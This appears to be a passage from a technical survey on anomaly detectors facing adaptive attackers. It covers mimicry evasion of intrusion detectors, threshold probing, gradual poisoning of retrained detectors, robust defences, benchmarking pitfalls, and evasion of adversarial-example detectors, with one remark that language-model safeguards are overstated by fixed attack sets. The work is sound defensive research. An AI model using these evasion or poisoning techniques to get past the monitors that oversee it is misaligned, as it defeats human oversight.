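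They may be conceding too much. The network's prediction depends on everything the program has done so far, so familiar transitions in an unfamiliar order could still get high scores. In the same tests, a simpler model that looks only at pairs of consecutive calls caught just 7.1% of the attacks, which suggests that context matters. But that model also flagged about 17% of normal runs, a higher rate than for attacks, so it may just have been badly tuned. Only a test with attacks built to imitate normal runs would show how much harder WADE is to evade than pH. In 2002, Wagner and Soto asked that every proposal for a new intrusion detector include a detailed analysis of evasion.

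Tightening WADE's thresholds to catch imitators would cause more false alarms. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, only about 19% of alarms are genuine even at the false-alarm rate it already has, 0.42%, according to Campestrini and colleagues.

### Anomalies among the most ordinary records

Foorthuis (2020), in *Algorithmic Frameworks for the Detection of High-Density Anomalies*, studies records that are odd in some respect but sit in the most crowded part of the data. Fraudsters who fill in forms also try to stay close to legitimate behaviour, so a tax return with one or two unusual entries can be more suspicious than one that is unusual throughout. Most detectors score the second return higher, because their scores rise with the number of unusual values.

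Foorthuis created datasets with such anomalies planted by hand. One contained six anomalies among 25,853 records. Each anomaly had ordinary numerical values but belonged to a category that was rare among records with similar numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector, which gives high scores to points far from their neighbours, ranked one of the six in its top 40 records and two in its top 100. The rest of the top 100 were isolated points that Foorthuis had included as harmless noise.

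His remedy runs an ordinary detector twice, once on all the attributes and once on only the numerical ones. It then moves records that look isolated in the second run out of the top ranks. The records left at the top are unusual overall but have ordinary numerical values. On the same dataset, this method ranked all six anomalies in the first six places.

These tests show that ordinary detectors can rank such anomalies below noise, but they don't show that the remedy would withstand an attacker. Nobody adapted the planted records to the detector, and each still had a rare combination of values for the method to find. A fraudster who also chose a category that fit the other values would avoid such a combination, like a thief who buys groceries at the cardholder's usual shop. The remedy also moves numerically isolated records to the far end of the ranking, so a fraudster could escape an investigator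 who reads only the top by submitting more unusual numbers. Foorthuis notes that both ends of the ranking contain anomalies, so an investigator could check both, but would then have to deal with the noise again.

### What limits adaptation

An attack has to keep working after the attacker has disguised it. In the pH experiment, the attacker couldn't hide three of the original system calls, and the attack still worked only because it didn't need them. Similarly, part of the packet in a network attack has to trigger the flaw in the target program, and the attacker can't freely re-encode that part. Fogla and Lee point out that if this part alone deviates from the normal profile by more than the threshold allows, no blended version of the attack exists. Defenders therefore gain most from measuring features that an attack needs in order to work.

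Attackers also have incomplete knowledge of the detector. Wagner and Soto assume that the software behind a popular detector will leak, and that attackers can approximate its record of normal behaviour by examining similar machines. This is plausible for standard server software, but they didn't measure how much these records differ between machines. A bank's model of its customers is presumably harder to reconstruct.

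Even modest uncertainty about the threshold makes the attacker more cautious. In the theft example, suppose the attacker estimates the threshold at 2.576, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A larger theft earns more if it succeeds but is more likely to set off the alarm. The best amount to steal is about 2.13, which has a 7% chance of failure and an expected gain of 1.98, compared with 2.57 for an attacker who knows the threshold. If getting caught also carries a penalty of 10, such as a lost account or an arrest, the best amount falls to about 1.87. Secrecy and the penalty both help the defender by making thefts smaller, even though the alarm rarely sounds.

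An attacker can learn about a detector by probing it, that is, by sending test inputs and noting which ones raise an alarm. Suppose the attacker knows only that the threshold is between 0 and 5. Halving the interval each time locates the threshold to within 0.01 in nine probes, but five of those probes set off the alarm. If the attacker loses a stolen card with every alarm, that uses up five cards. The attacker could instead start at 0.1 and increase the amount by 0.1 each time. This takes 26 probes and locates the threshold less precisely, but only the last probe sets off the alarm, and the 25 before it are successful small thefts. To deter probing, a defender therefore has to watch for series of rising amounts as well as individual alarms.

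The pH and PAYL experiments don't show how much these burdens matter in practice. In both, the attacker worked offline with a copy or an estimate of the detector, so trying another variant took only computing time. Wagner and Soto say they did not study how much effort or knowledge an attacker would need.

### Attackers who reuse old methods

All this assumes that attackers adapt, and many may not. Writing a new attack takes skill, while copying an old one takes very little and is enough against targets with weak defences. Wagner and Soto picked an attack more or less at random and found that its malicious code also appeared in many other attack scripts that exploited unrelated flaws. They conjectured that the scripts' writers had copied it. If so, a detector that recognised this code would have caught attacks through flaws that its designers had never heard of.

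The copied code also included a routine for escaping from a common safeguard that confines a program to one part of the file system. Every script that used the code tried to escape by default, whether or not the target had the safeguard. Once one attacker has found a way round a popular defence, others can copy the method without understanding it. Wagner and Soto expected the same to happen with intrusion detectors if enough sites installed them. Old attacks may therefore stay typical for longer when few sites use a detector, because attackers have less reason to work out how to evade it.

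When only some attackers have adapted, past statistics are still useful but easy to misread. Suppose that in the example with thefts, 10% of attempts come from attackers who know the threshold and 90% from attackers who repeat the old methods. The detector then catches about 89% of attempts, close to the 99.2% in the original test. But the adapted attackers earn 2.57 per attempt and the others 0.017, so the adapted 10% are responsible for about 94% of the losses. The old statistics still justify keeping the detector, because without it the other 90% would earn 5 per attempt, but they don't show how much money is still being lost or which attackers are taking it.

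The example also shows why records of caught attacks make reuse look more common than it is. Every true alarm comes from an attacker who did not adapt, so an operator who studies only the alarms will conclude that all attackers use old methods, however many adapted ones get through. To estimate the true mix, the operator needs information that doesn't depend on the detector, such as customers' complaints or audits of randomly chosen payments.

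Training on past attacks can also help a detector catch disguised ones, provided that attackers reuse the disguise. In *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014) tested this on web traffic with 27 kinds of attack. They first used a detector that draws a ball around the bulk of the data and flags whatever lies outside. It worked well on undisguised attacks, but when they disguised the attacks by adding common web headers, its score fell to 70%. The score considers only false-alarm rates up to 1%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

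Next, they labelled some of the training data, including disguised attacks, and required the ball to include the labelled normal traffic and exclude the labelled attacks. With labels on 15% of the data, the detector separated disguised attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly. No kind of attack appeared in both the training and the test data, so the detector hadn't merely memorised particular attacks. But the disguise was the same in both, and nobody devised a new one in response to the retrained detector.

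How a detector uses past attacks also matters. In a simulation by Görnitz and colleagues, the training data contained one cluster of anomalies and the test data contained two more. Ordinary classifiers, which learn a boundary between normal data and known anomalies, did worse than a detector that ignored the labels, because their training gave no basis for flagging the new clusters. The method that kept the ball around normal data and used the labels to adjust it did better than either. It uses past attacks to refine the boundary but does not rely on future attacks resembling them.

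## Drift and corrupted baselines

The examples so far kept P fixed while attackers changed Q. In practice, P changes too. A bank takes on younger customers, a software update makes a program call its functions in a new order, and shops take more money in December. Researchers call such changes drift, whether they affect nominal data, anomalies or both.

A frozen detector, one that never retrains, usually raises more false alarms when the nominal data drift. In the earlier theft example, the detector flags values above 2.576 or below −2.576, for a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the mean of the nominal data rises by one standard deviation, the rate becomes 5.8%, and if it rises by two, 28%. Other kinds of drift go unnoticed. If the standard deviation of the nominal data halves, false alarms almost vanish and the operator sees no reason to retrain, but the detector still misses a theft of 2.57,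 which is now more than five standard deviations from the mean.

Detectors can go out of date quickly. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) used six months of traffic records from Abilene, an American backbone network. The traffic changed so much that a standard detector performed inconsistently from week to week, though the paper could not establish whether other networks change as much. Malware detectors have to handle changes in both legitimate and malicious software, because people keep writing new programs of both kinds. Misses and false alarms can then rise together, and a test that mixes old and new samples at random will hide the increase.

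### The same records from customers and from thieves

Retraining on recent data is the obvious response to drift, but it lets everyone who supplies data, including attackers, influence what the detector learns as normal. Poisoning means inserting data into the training stream so that the detector learns a false picture of normal. Anyone who can open an account and make payments can do this without access to the bank's computers or old records.

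Suppose the average payment at a bank rises by 1% a week. Prices may be going up, or a gang with a few hundred accounts may be gradually raising its own payments so that a large theft will later look ordinary. The two cases differ in who made the payments and why, but the detector receives only the amounts. If the gang copies what a growing group of wealthy customers would do, the amounts are the same either way, and no calculation on them can tell the gang from the customers. Rubinstein and colleagues give this as the reason anomaly detection is hard when traffic changes over time.

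Poisoning is easier to detect when it is done quickly. The fastest attack on the simple detector described below puts every inserted point at the edge of what the detector accepts, where legitimate data may rarely cluster. A slower attacker can use less extreme points but needs more of them.

Some attackers poison a detector's training data to cause so many false alarms that its users would probably switch it off, rather than to make it miss attacks. In *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein attacked an open-source spam filter with spam that contained many words common in legitimate email. When these messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter's false-alarm rate rose to 40%.

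### How many points it takes to move a mean

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much data an attacker needs against a simple detector. The detector raises an alarm at any input further than a radius R from the mean of its training data, and it learns from the inputs it accepts. They assumed the attacker knows the mean and the radius at all times. If the attack lies 4R from the mean, the attacker must move the mean 3R towards it before the detector will accept it.

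The most effective inserted point lies exactly in that direction and as far out as the detector allows, at a distance R from the current mean. If the detector has averaged n points, one such point moves the mean by R/(n + 1). The next moves it by R/(n + 2), because it has one more old point to outweigh. After i insertions, the mean has moved

R · (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≈ R · ln(1 + i/n).

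With n = 1,000, a shift of 3R therefore takes 1,000 · (e³ − 1), or about 19,100 points. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance, a result that Kloft and Laskov credit to Nelson and Joseph.

A detector that weights all past points equally also responds more and more slowly to legitimate changes. If it has averaged a million payments when customers start spending more, it needs another million to close half the gap between its mean and the new average. To keep up with drift, it has to give older points less weight. If each new point gets a weight of 1/1,000 and the weights of older points shrink to compensate, the detector closes half the gap after about 700 payments. But each point the adversary inserts then moves the mean by R/1,000, however many came before it, so 3,000 points are enough to shift it by 3R.

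| Shift the attacker needs | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed if it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18R | 197 | 180 |
| R | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3R | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5R | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A long memory defends well against distant attacks but hardly at all against close ones. For their tests on web traffic, Kloft and Laskov took 20 kinds of attack from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security, and gave them attributes typical of ordinary requests. This put the attacks close to the boundary, only 0.06R to 0.18R outside it.

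Kloft and Laskov studied several rules for what a detector discards when it adds a new point, and none of them stopped the attack. When the detector discarded the oldest point, a random point, or the current average, the shift grew in proportion to the number of inserted points (on average, for the random rule). Discarding the old point most similar to the new one should preserve the variety of the data, but in simulations with 100 training points the attack still made steady progress, and it went faster in higher dimensions. On real web traffic, an attacker who controlled all new data succeeded after overwriting at most 35% of the 250 training requests.

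### The pull of honest traffic

These figures leave out honest traffic, which keeps arriving and drags the mean back. Let v be the fraction of new training points that come from the attacker, and suppose the detector forgets, so that each point has a weight of 1/n. An attacker's point pushes the mean forward by R/n. Once the mean has moved a distance D, an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, because honest points are centred on the original mean. The two forces balance when vR = (1 − v)D, which gives

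D = R · v / (1 − v).

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the mean by about 0.05R, and one who supplies half can move it by R. A shift of 3R requires 75% of the data. The 3,000-point attack is therefore easy only when there are almost no honest users.

According to the formula, the attacker must supply at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 web attacks is used. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack with the highest requirement, which succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Supplying that much traffic would cost very little on a site with a hundred visitors a day, but they point out that it could be very expensive on a popular site.

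The bound assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In reality, once the mean has moved, some honest points on the far side fall outside the radius. They raise false alarms and drop out of the training data, so they no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds delta, the detector returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating for a while. The bound becomes

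D = R · (v + delta · (1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − delta)).

With v at 5% and delta at 0.5%, this is 0.058R instead of 0.053R, so the guarantee loses little.

The assumption that honest data come from a fixed distribution is more awkward, because drift was the reason for updating the detector. If customers change their habits quickly, false alarms can exceed delta without any attack. The safeguard then restores an outdated mean and switches off the updates that would have corrected it.

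Bhargava, in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, estimates the expected minimum number of poisoned samples needed to hide an anomaly from three common detectors. These are the one-class support vector machine; DBSCAN, which groups points in crowded regions and treats the rest as outliers; and LOF, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. Bhargava checked the estimates against the number of samples needed to hide real anomalies in standard datasets. An operator deciding whether a detector is worth deploying can compare the estimate with the number of inputs an outsider could plausibly submit.

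Gradual poisoning also works against neural networks. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied autoencoders that monitor industrial control systems and keep training as data arrive. These detectors learn to reproduce normal signals and raise an alarm when they reproduce one badly. The attacker inserted a series of signals that moved step by step from normal toward the attack, until the detector reproduced the attack signal well enough to stay below the alarm threshold.

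### Slow poisoning of a network detector

Rubinstein and colleagues tested poisoning on the kind of detector that had performed poorly on Abilene's changing traffic. Every five minutes, the detector receives the volume of traffic on each link of the network. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of their variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns by computing the directions in which the data vary most. The detector treats the patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit them.

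The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along a particular route. In the week before, the attacker sends extra traffic along that route in irregular amounts. This makes the route's volume vary more, so PCA includes that variation among the normal patterns. The later flood fits these patterns, so the detector is less likely to flag it.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic on the entry link added the most traffic when that link was already busy. When this raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the miss rate rose to 28%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same increase in traffic and to over 90% with an increase of about 30%. Rubinstein and colleagues consider that much knowledge unrealistic, and included this attacker to find the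 limits of the method.

The detector retrains every week after discarding whatever the previous version flagged, but an attacker can get past this filter by adding poison gradually. In a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker started with a little extra traffic and increased it so that average traffic on the links grew by a fixed percentage each week. After three weeks, the detector missed 50% of floods with 5% weekly growth and more than 70% with 15% growth. Reaching a 50% miss rate in a single week took an increase of about 18%.

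The weekly screening rejected only about 5% of the added traffic when growth was 5% or less. At 15% growth, it rejected much more at first, but after a month the accepted poison had corrupted the detector, and the rejection rate fell to the same level. Each version of the detector screened the data for the next, so each small error led the next version to accept a slightly larger one.

Rubinstein and colleagues ran the gradual attack on synthetic traffic that followed the same pattern every week, because the real records varied too much. This favoured the defender, since legitimate drift in real traffic would have helped hide the attack, although it would also have made a steady weekly increase harder to plan.

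### Attacks that were in the training data all along

Training data can be corrupt even when nobody has poisoned it. In *X-WAD*, Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026) trained two small language models on the web requests labelled normal in a public dataset. The dataset contains about 525,000 normal requests and 383,000 attacks, all recorded on one web server. A firewall labelled the requests, and the dataset's creators then corrected some of its mistakes. Each request's anomaly score is the average improbability of its pieces of text, so this is density-based detection with a modern model.

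The two detectors missed 23.96% and 14.82% of attacks, and adjusting the training procedure barely helped. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin then coloured each piece of text by the probability the model assigned it. In one missed attack, the model scored a command to print the server's password file as ordinary text. They searched the training data for such commands and found many in requests labelled normal. In total, about 13.8% of the dataset had the wrong label. They corrected only requests labelled normal, which implies that almost a quarter of the supposedly clean data were attacks.

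After Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin corrected the labels and retrained the models, the miss rates fell to 3.02% and 2.12%. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the corrections also changed the test data. Up to about 125,000 requests were relabelled as attacks, and if these were easy to catch, they would lower the miss rate by themselves. But even if every remaining miss came from the original attacks, the detectors would have missed only about 4% and 3% of those, so most of the improvement must come from cleaner training data. Some of the new labels may be wrong, because only a sample was checked by hand.

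Nobody designed this contamination to deceive a detector, and a search could find the obvious attack commands in it. A deliberate poisoner would try not to leave such traces. The researchers also noticed the problem only because they had labelled attacks to test on, and an operator with a newly deployed detector often has none.

### Remedies and what they assume

Robust statistics limits how far a minority of points can move an estimate. The numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.6, and changing the 12 to 100 raises it to 40. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, is 1 in both cases. Rubinstein and colleagues used this measure to build Antidote, a replacement for the PCA detector. Antidote looks for the directions in which the data have the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance, so a few bursts of extra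 traffic have little influence. It also sets its alarm threshold with medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares the PCA detector with Antidote on the Abilene data. Without poisoning, they perform about equally well. When poisoning raises traffic by 10%, the trade-off between misses and false alarms gets much worse for the PCA detector and only slightly worse for Antidote. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) adds that Antidote also has a significantly lower false-alarm rate under poisoning.

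The protection depends on most of the data being honest. If three of the five numbers above came from an attacker, the attacker could set the median to any value. Robust methods also can't distinguish an attacker's data from that of a new group of customers. They give little weight to either while it is rare, so a bank that opens a branch for students may keep treating student payments as outliers until there are enough of them to shift the median.

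*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) found that lowering the alarm threshold or monitoring longer stretches of data also helps, though too low a threshold causes false alarms. The experiments also included a pair of detectors, one for short sequences of measurements and one for long sequences, with an alarm raised if either detected an anomaly. The pair was harder to poison than either detector alone because the attacker had to mislead both with the same data. This defense assumes that data that mislead one detector don't also mislead the other.

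An operator can also delay updates and inspect the data first. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and using them to estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from them. This works if poisoning causes extra false alarms within the storage period. A slow enough attack may not cause them in that time, and as the Abilene experiments showed, screening the data with the current detector carries its mistakes into the next one. Bhargava tried to recognise poisoning by the drift it causes. The method could detect attacks, but it made the anomaly detector less accurate. Methods that keep the false-alarm rate near delta for arbitrary sequences of data don't solve the problem either, because they don't limit the miss rate.

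Trusted reference data provide a check from outside the training stream. A bank might keep one set of payments that customers have confirmed by phone and another of known frauds. If an updated detector starts to accept the old frauds, the update has made it worse, whether or not anyone intended that. But the check covers only attacks that resemble the stored ones. The confirmed payments also go out of date, and when the new detector disagrees with them, the cause may be poisoning or ordinary drift. The bank therefore has to keep collecting confirmations in a way that thieves can't influence.

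Random audits can provide fresh reference data with less effort. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin suggest drawing a random sample of accepted inputs and examining how the detector scored each part of them. If 5% of a bank's new training payments are poisoned, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The investigator still has to recognise it, and because a good poisoner's payments look ordinary, this requires finding out who made the sampled payments.

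## Testing a detector when attacks change

A bank that audits payments can also use the results to test its detector. Once investigators know which payments were thefts, the bank can score all the audited payments and see how the thefts rank. Researchers usually summarise such a test with the AUC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random nominal point. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Drawing a random anomaly requires a distribution of anomalies, Q, so a detector's AUC is undefined until someone specifies Q.

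Suppose there are two types of fraud. The detector has an AUC of 0.99 against type A and 0.55, little better than guessing, against type B. If 95% of frauds are type A, the overall AUC is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.968. If 95% are type B, it falls to 0.572, even though the detector and its scores haven't changed.

The AUC also averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. To see how much this matters, suppose the scores of nominal payments and of each type of fraud follow normal distributions with the same spread. The AUCs then determine how many frauds the detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

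| | Type A only | Type B only | 95% A, 5% B | 5% A, 95% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.968 | 0.572 |
| Frauds caught | 58% | 0.2% | 55% | 3% |

In this example, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 still misses 42% of frauds. Once the bank deploys it, the mix is unlikely to stay at 95% type A, because type B almost always succeeds. The bank can't recover the result for each type from the average, but if it has the separate results, it can calculate the average for any mix.

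### Rare attacks and false alarms

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common attacks are, as well as on their type. Stefan Axelsson pointed this out for intrusion detection in 2000. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 20 of them are attacks, and the detector catches all 20 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless events. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. To make half of them genuine, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 50,000 harmless events.

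If the attackers adapt and the detector then catches only two attacks a day, the number of alarms falls from about 1,020 to about 1,002. The number of false alarms varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 32, so an operator who counts alarms won't notice the drop.

Attacks are much more common in most published tests than in practice. According to Emmott and colleagues, anomalies make up between 1% and 10% of the data in most experiments, and as much as 30% in some. If a detector catches every anomaly and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 99% of its alarms are genuine when anomalies make up 10% of the data, but only 1% are genuine when anomalies make up one in 100,000 data points, as in many security applications.

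### How the choice of benchmark affects results

Emmott and colleagues measured how much a detector's results depend on the test data. They took 19 public datasets, on subjects such as wine and particle physics, and divided each into a nominal part and an anomalous part. If a dataset had several classes, they grouped the classes so that the two parts were hard to tell apart. If it had a numerical outcome, they split it at the median. They then drew 25,685 benchmarks from these datasets and varied four properties:

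- **Frequency:** anomalies made up between 0.1% and 10% of the points.
- **Difficulty:** a classifier that had access to the labels estimated how easily each point could be mistaken for one of the other kind.
- **Clustering:** the anomalies were either more tightly packed than the nominal points or more scattered.
- **Irrelevant features:** some benchmarks had extra columns of randomly drawn values, which carried no information about which points were anomalies.

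Across eight detectors, each run on every benchmark, detection tended to get harder as each of the four properties increased. In 28% of the benchmarks with the easiest points and 75% of those with the hardest, no detector had an AUC clearly better than that of a random ranking.

To compare how much these factors mattered, they fitted a statistical model that predicted each result from the dataset, the detection algorithm and the four properties. They left out one factor at a time and recorded how much less of the variation the model explained. They did this for the AUC and for average precision, which is high when a detector puts anomalies at the very top of its ranking. The full model explained 50% of the variation in AUC and 64% in average precision (both on transformed scales).

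| Factor left out | Loss for AUC, in percentage points | Loss for average precision, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 24.0 | 11.9 |
| Frequency | 7.1 | 22.7 |
| Algorithm | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Difficulty | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant features | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Clustering | 1.1 | 3.8 |

Emmott and colleagues found that the dataset and the frequency of anomalies both affected results more than the algorithm did. A new detector may therefore outperform others in a publication because of the choice of test data. Isolation Forest did best on average, but a kernel density estimate had a higher AUC when there were no irrelevant features, and a method that compares the angles between neighbouring points did best when anomalies were tightly clustered. Using only four of the datasets, a dishonest researcher could make either of two other algorithms appear best by choosing which of the two performance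 measures to report.

They also tested a trivial detector that scores each point by its distance from the mean of the data. Isolation Forest's AUC was typically only about 11% higher than the trivial detector's. Two of the eight detectors did worse than the trivial one, although the researchers thought they might not have tuned those two properly.

None of these benchmarks includes an attacker who responds to the detector. Difficulty is the closest substitute, because adversaries try to blend in with nominal data. But a point's difficulty in the benchmark doesn't depend on the detector being tested, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that are hard for one particular detector. Even without attackers, it isn't clear how far benchmark results carry over to real problems. *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2013), an earlier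 version of the study, left to future work whether the benchmark most similar to a real problem predicts which algorithm will work best on it.

### Labelled anomalies that mislead the detector

Unrepresentative anomalies can also do harm in the training data. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) found that labelled anomalies can improve a neural network's detection of some anomalies and worsen its detection of others. Labelled attacks did help in the web-traffic experiments of Görnitz and colleagues, which used a detector that fits a ball around normal data.

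One study trained one detector on normal data alone and another on the same data plus labelled anomalies of one kind. It then compared how many anomalies of each kind the two detectors caught at the same false-alarm rate. The study repeated this comparison with six neural-network detectors on three datasets, including one of small pictures of clothing and one of radio signals in which the anomaly was misuse of mobile-phone frequencies.

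In one clothing experiment, tops were treated as normal and the labelled anomalies were shirts, which look similar. The labels helped the detector catch shirts and pullovers but made it miss more of some items that look nothing like shirts. The effect was larger in the radio data. Labels for one kind of misuse raised the detection rate for that kind and a similar one from almost zero to more than 93%, while the rate for two other kinds fell by more than 50%.

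Labels did little harm when the labelled anomalies looked very different from the nominal data. When sneakers were the labelled anomaly, the detector caught at least 80% of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and its results for other clothes hardly changed. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the nominal data force larger changes in how the network scores everything else. Using both shirts and sneakers as labelled anomalies improved detection of most kinds of clothing but made trousers harder to detect.

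When a bank retrains its detector on last year's frauds, the frauds that resemble ordinary payments seem the most valuable to learn from, but they are also the most likely to weaken the detector against other kinds of fraud. A test on more of last year's frauds would show the improvement but not this weakness.

Ye and colleagues also prove how many labelled points are enough to estimate the difference between two detectors. As in the insect survey, the number grows with 1/a², where a is the fraction of anomalies. But the theorem holds only if the test anomalies come from the same distribution as those the detector will face in use, so the bank can't use it to learn how retraining will affect frauds that nobody has committed yet.

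### Detectors of manipulated inputs

Attacks that respond to a model have been studied most in image classification. A small change to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) classes adversarial examples as intentional anomalies, which, unlike unintentional anomalies, depend on the model under attack.

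Classifiers that label manipulated images correctly are hard to build, so many researchers tried to detect the manipulation instead. Early detectors did well against the attacks their designers tried, but Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and evaded all ten. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use.

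The detectors relied on properties that their designers believed all manipulated images had, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that these properties were not intrinsic to such images. The designers had in effect learned the Q of particular attack methods. Similarly, a high detection rate on a fixed set of known attacks probably overstates how well a language model's safeguards work against people who can keep changing their prompts.

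Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, describe a detector that recognised the attacks it had learned from but did poorly against unknown ones. They also doubt that tests should always assume a fully informed attacker. They accept that an attacker may know everything about the classifier but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows everything about a detector deployed beside it.

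A test with an uninformed attacker measures how well the detector protects while it stays secret. Repeating the test with an informed attacker shows how much of that protection would remain if the secret got out.

Miller and colleagues also criticise how researchers count successful attacks. Larger changes to an image are more likely to fool the classifier, but they may also be easier to detect. An attack therefore succeeds only if it fools the classifier and evades the detector. The detector's false alarms also matter because rejecting unmanipulated images makes the classifier less useful.

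### Testing inputs in batches

Some recent detectors test a batch of inputs together instead of judging each one separately, so that small deviations add up. In the example with two types of fraud, type B raises the average score by only about 0.18 standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches 7% of these frauds when it judges payments one at a time. If it averages the scores of 50 payments, all of them type B, it raises an alarm 35% of the time, and with 500 payments, 99% of the time.

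*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to manipulated images. It compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the classifier's features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from an image just before it assigns a label. USAD compares how widely the features spread and how they change when the tester adds a little random noise to each image, whereas earlier batch tests mostly compared average features.

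To set the threshold, USAD pools the reference set and the batch being tested, divides the pool at random many times and computes the difference between the two parts each time. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. A clean batch from the same distribution as the reference set is no different from a random part of the pool, so USAD raises a false alarm on such a batch at most 5% of the time. This guarantee doesn't require Q.

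The detection rate does depend on the attack. Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10, the small photographs mentioned earlier, against attackers who could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm when every image in the batch was manipulated. It also gives results for MMD-DUAL, a general-purpose batch test from 2025, and for a version of USAD that compares only the spread of the features. The adaptive attackers adjusted their images to the test they faced.

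| Images in the batch | MMD-DUAL, ordinary attack | USAD, ordinary attack | USAD, adaptive attack | Spread only, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 100% | 82% | 19% |
| 20 | 98% | 100% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The spread test alone also caught every batch of every size under the ordinary attack, so its fragility was visible only under the adaptive attack. The noise comparison was less fragile. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of making an image that is stable under noise and still fools the classifier.

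Attackers can also hide manipulated images among clean ones. In batches of 50 with 20 manipulated images, USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time against the ordinary attack. With ten manipulated images, the rate fell to 35%, while the spread test alone still reached 78%. A different detector therefore did better in each of the two experiments. Neither experiment tested an adaptive attack hidden among clean images, although an attacker could combine the two.

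If only a fifth of the payments in a batch are fraudulent, the average score shifts a fifth as much as it would if all of them were, and the bank needs about 25 times as many payments to detect the shift. For the type B frauds, that means about 12,500 payments instead of 500. If only one event in 100,000 were an attack, the batch would need trillions of events. Batch tests are therefore most useful against attackers who have to send many inputs in a short time, and of little use against someone who needs to succeed only once.

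An alarm also applies to the whole batch, so the operator still has to find the manipulated inputs. Zhou and colleagues propose ranking the images by how much each contributed to the alarm, but their guarantees cover only batches. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, a service that tests a million clean images a day in batches of 50 would have up to 1,000 false alarms to investigate each day.

USAD also needs access to the classifier's internals and a clean reference set that matches current traffic. If users start sending different kinds of photographs, the test may raise a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues could still distinguish one such harmless change from attacks, but they acknowledge that other changes might set off the test.

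USAD's detection rate provably approaches 100% as the batch and the reference set grow, if the attack changes at least one of the two quantities that USAD measures. The proof doesn't cover attacks that leave both unchanged. The adaptive attackers in the experiments didn't manage to do this, but a better attack might.

### What a robust detector implies

Without attacking a detector, researchers can also check a strong claim about how well it detects single manipulated inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though possibly a very slow one. If that classifier would be implausibly good, the claim is suspect.

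Suppose a system either labels an image or raises an alarm, and x is an unmanipulated photograph of a cat. The system is robust at distance e around x if it labels x "cat" and, for every image within distance e of x, either gives the label "cat" or raises an alarm. An attacker who stays within that distance can cause an alarm but not a wrong label.

The slow classifier has no alarm, so it must label every image. Given an image z, it searches through all images within distance e/2 of z until it finds one that doesn't raise an alarm in the original system. It then gives z that image's label. If it finds none, it picks any label.

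Suppose an attacker has made z by changing x by at most e/2. The search is certain to find an image that raises no alarm, because x raises none and is within e/2 of z. It might find another image first, but any image within e/2 of z is within e/2 + e/2 = e of x. The original system is robust at that distance, so it must label any such image "cat" if the image raises no alarm. The slow classifier therefore labels z correctly.

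If the original system is robust at distance e around 80% of photographs, the slow classifier is robust at distance e/2 around at least the same 80%. A clean photograph that raises an alarm isn't among the 80%, so a detector can't pass this check by rejecting almost everything.

The search is far too slow to run. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are about 10^2,931 images to search. But the slow classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. So a researcher who claims to have a robust detector is also claiming that the amount of data used to train it is enough for a robust classifier.

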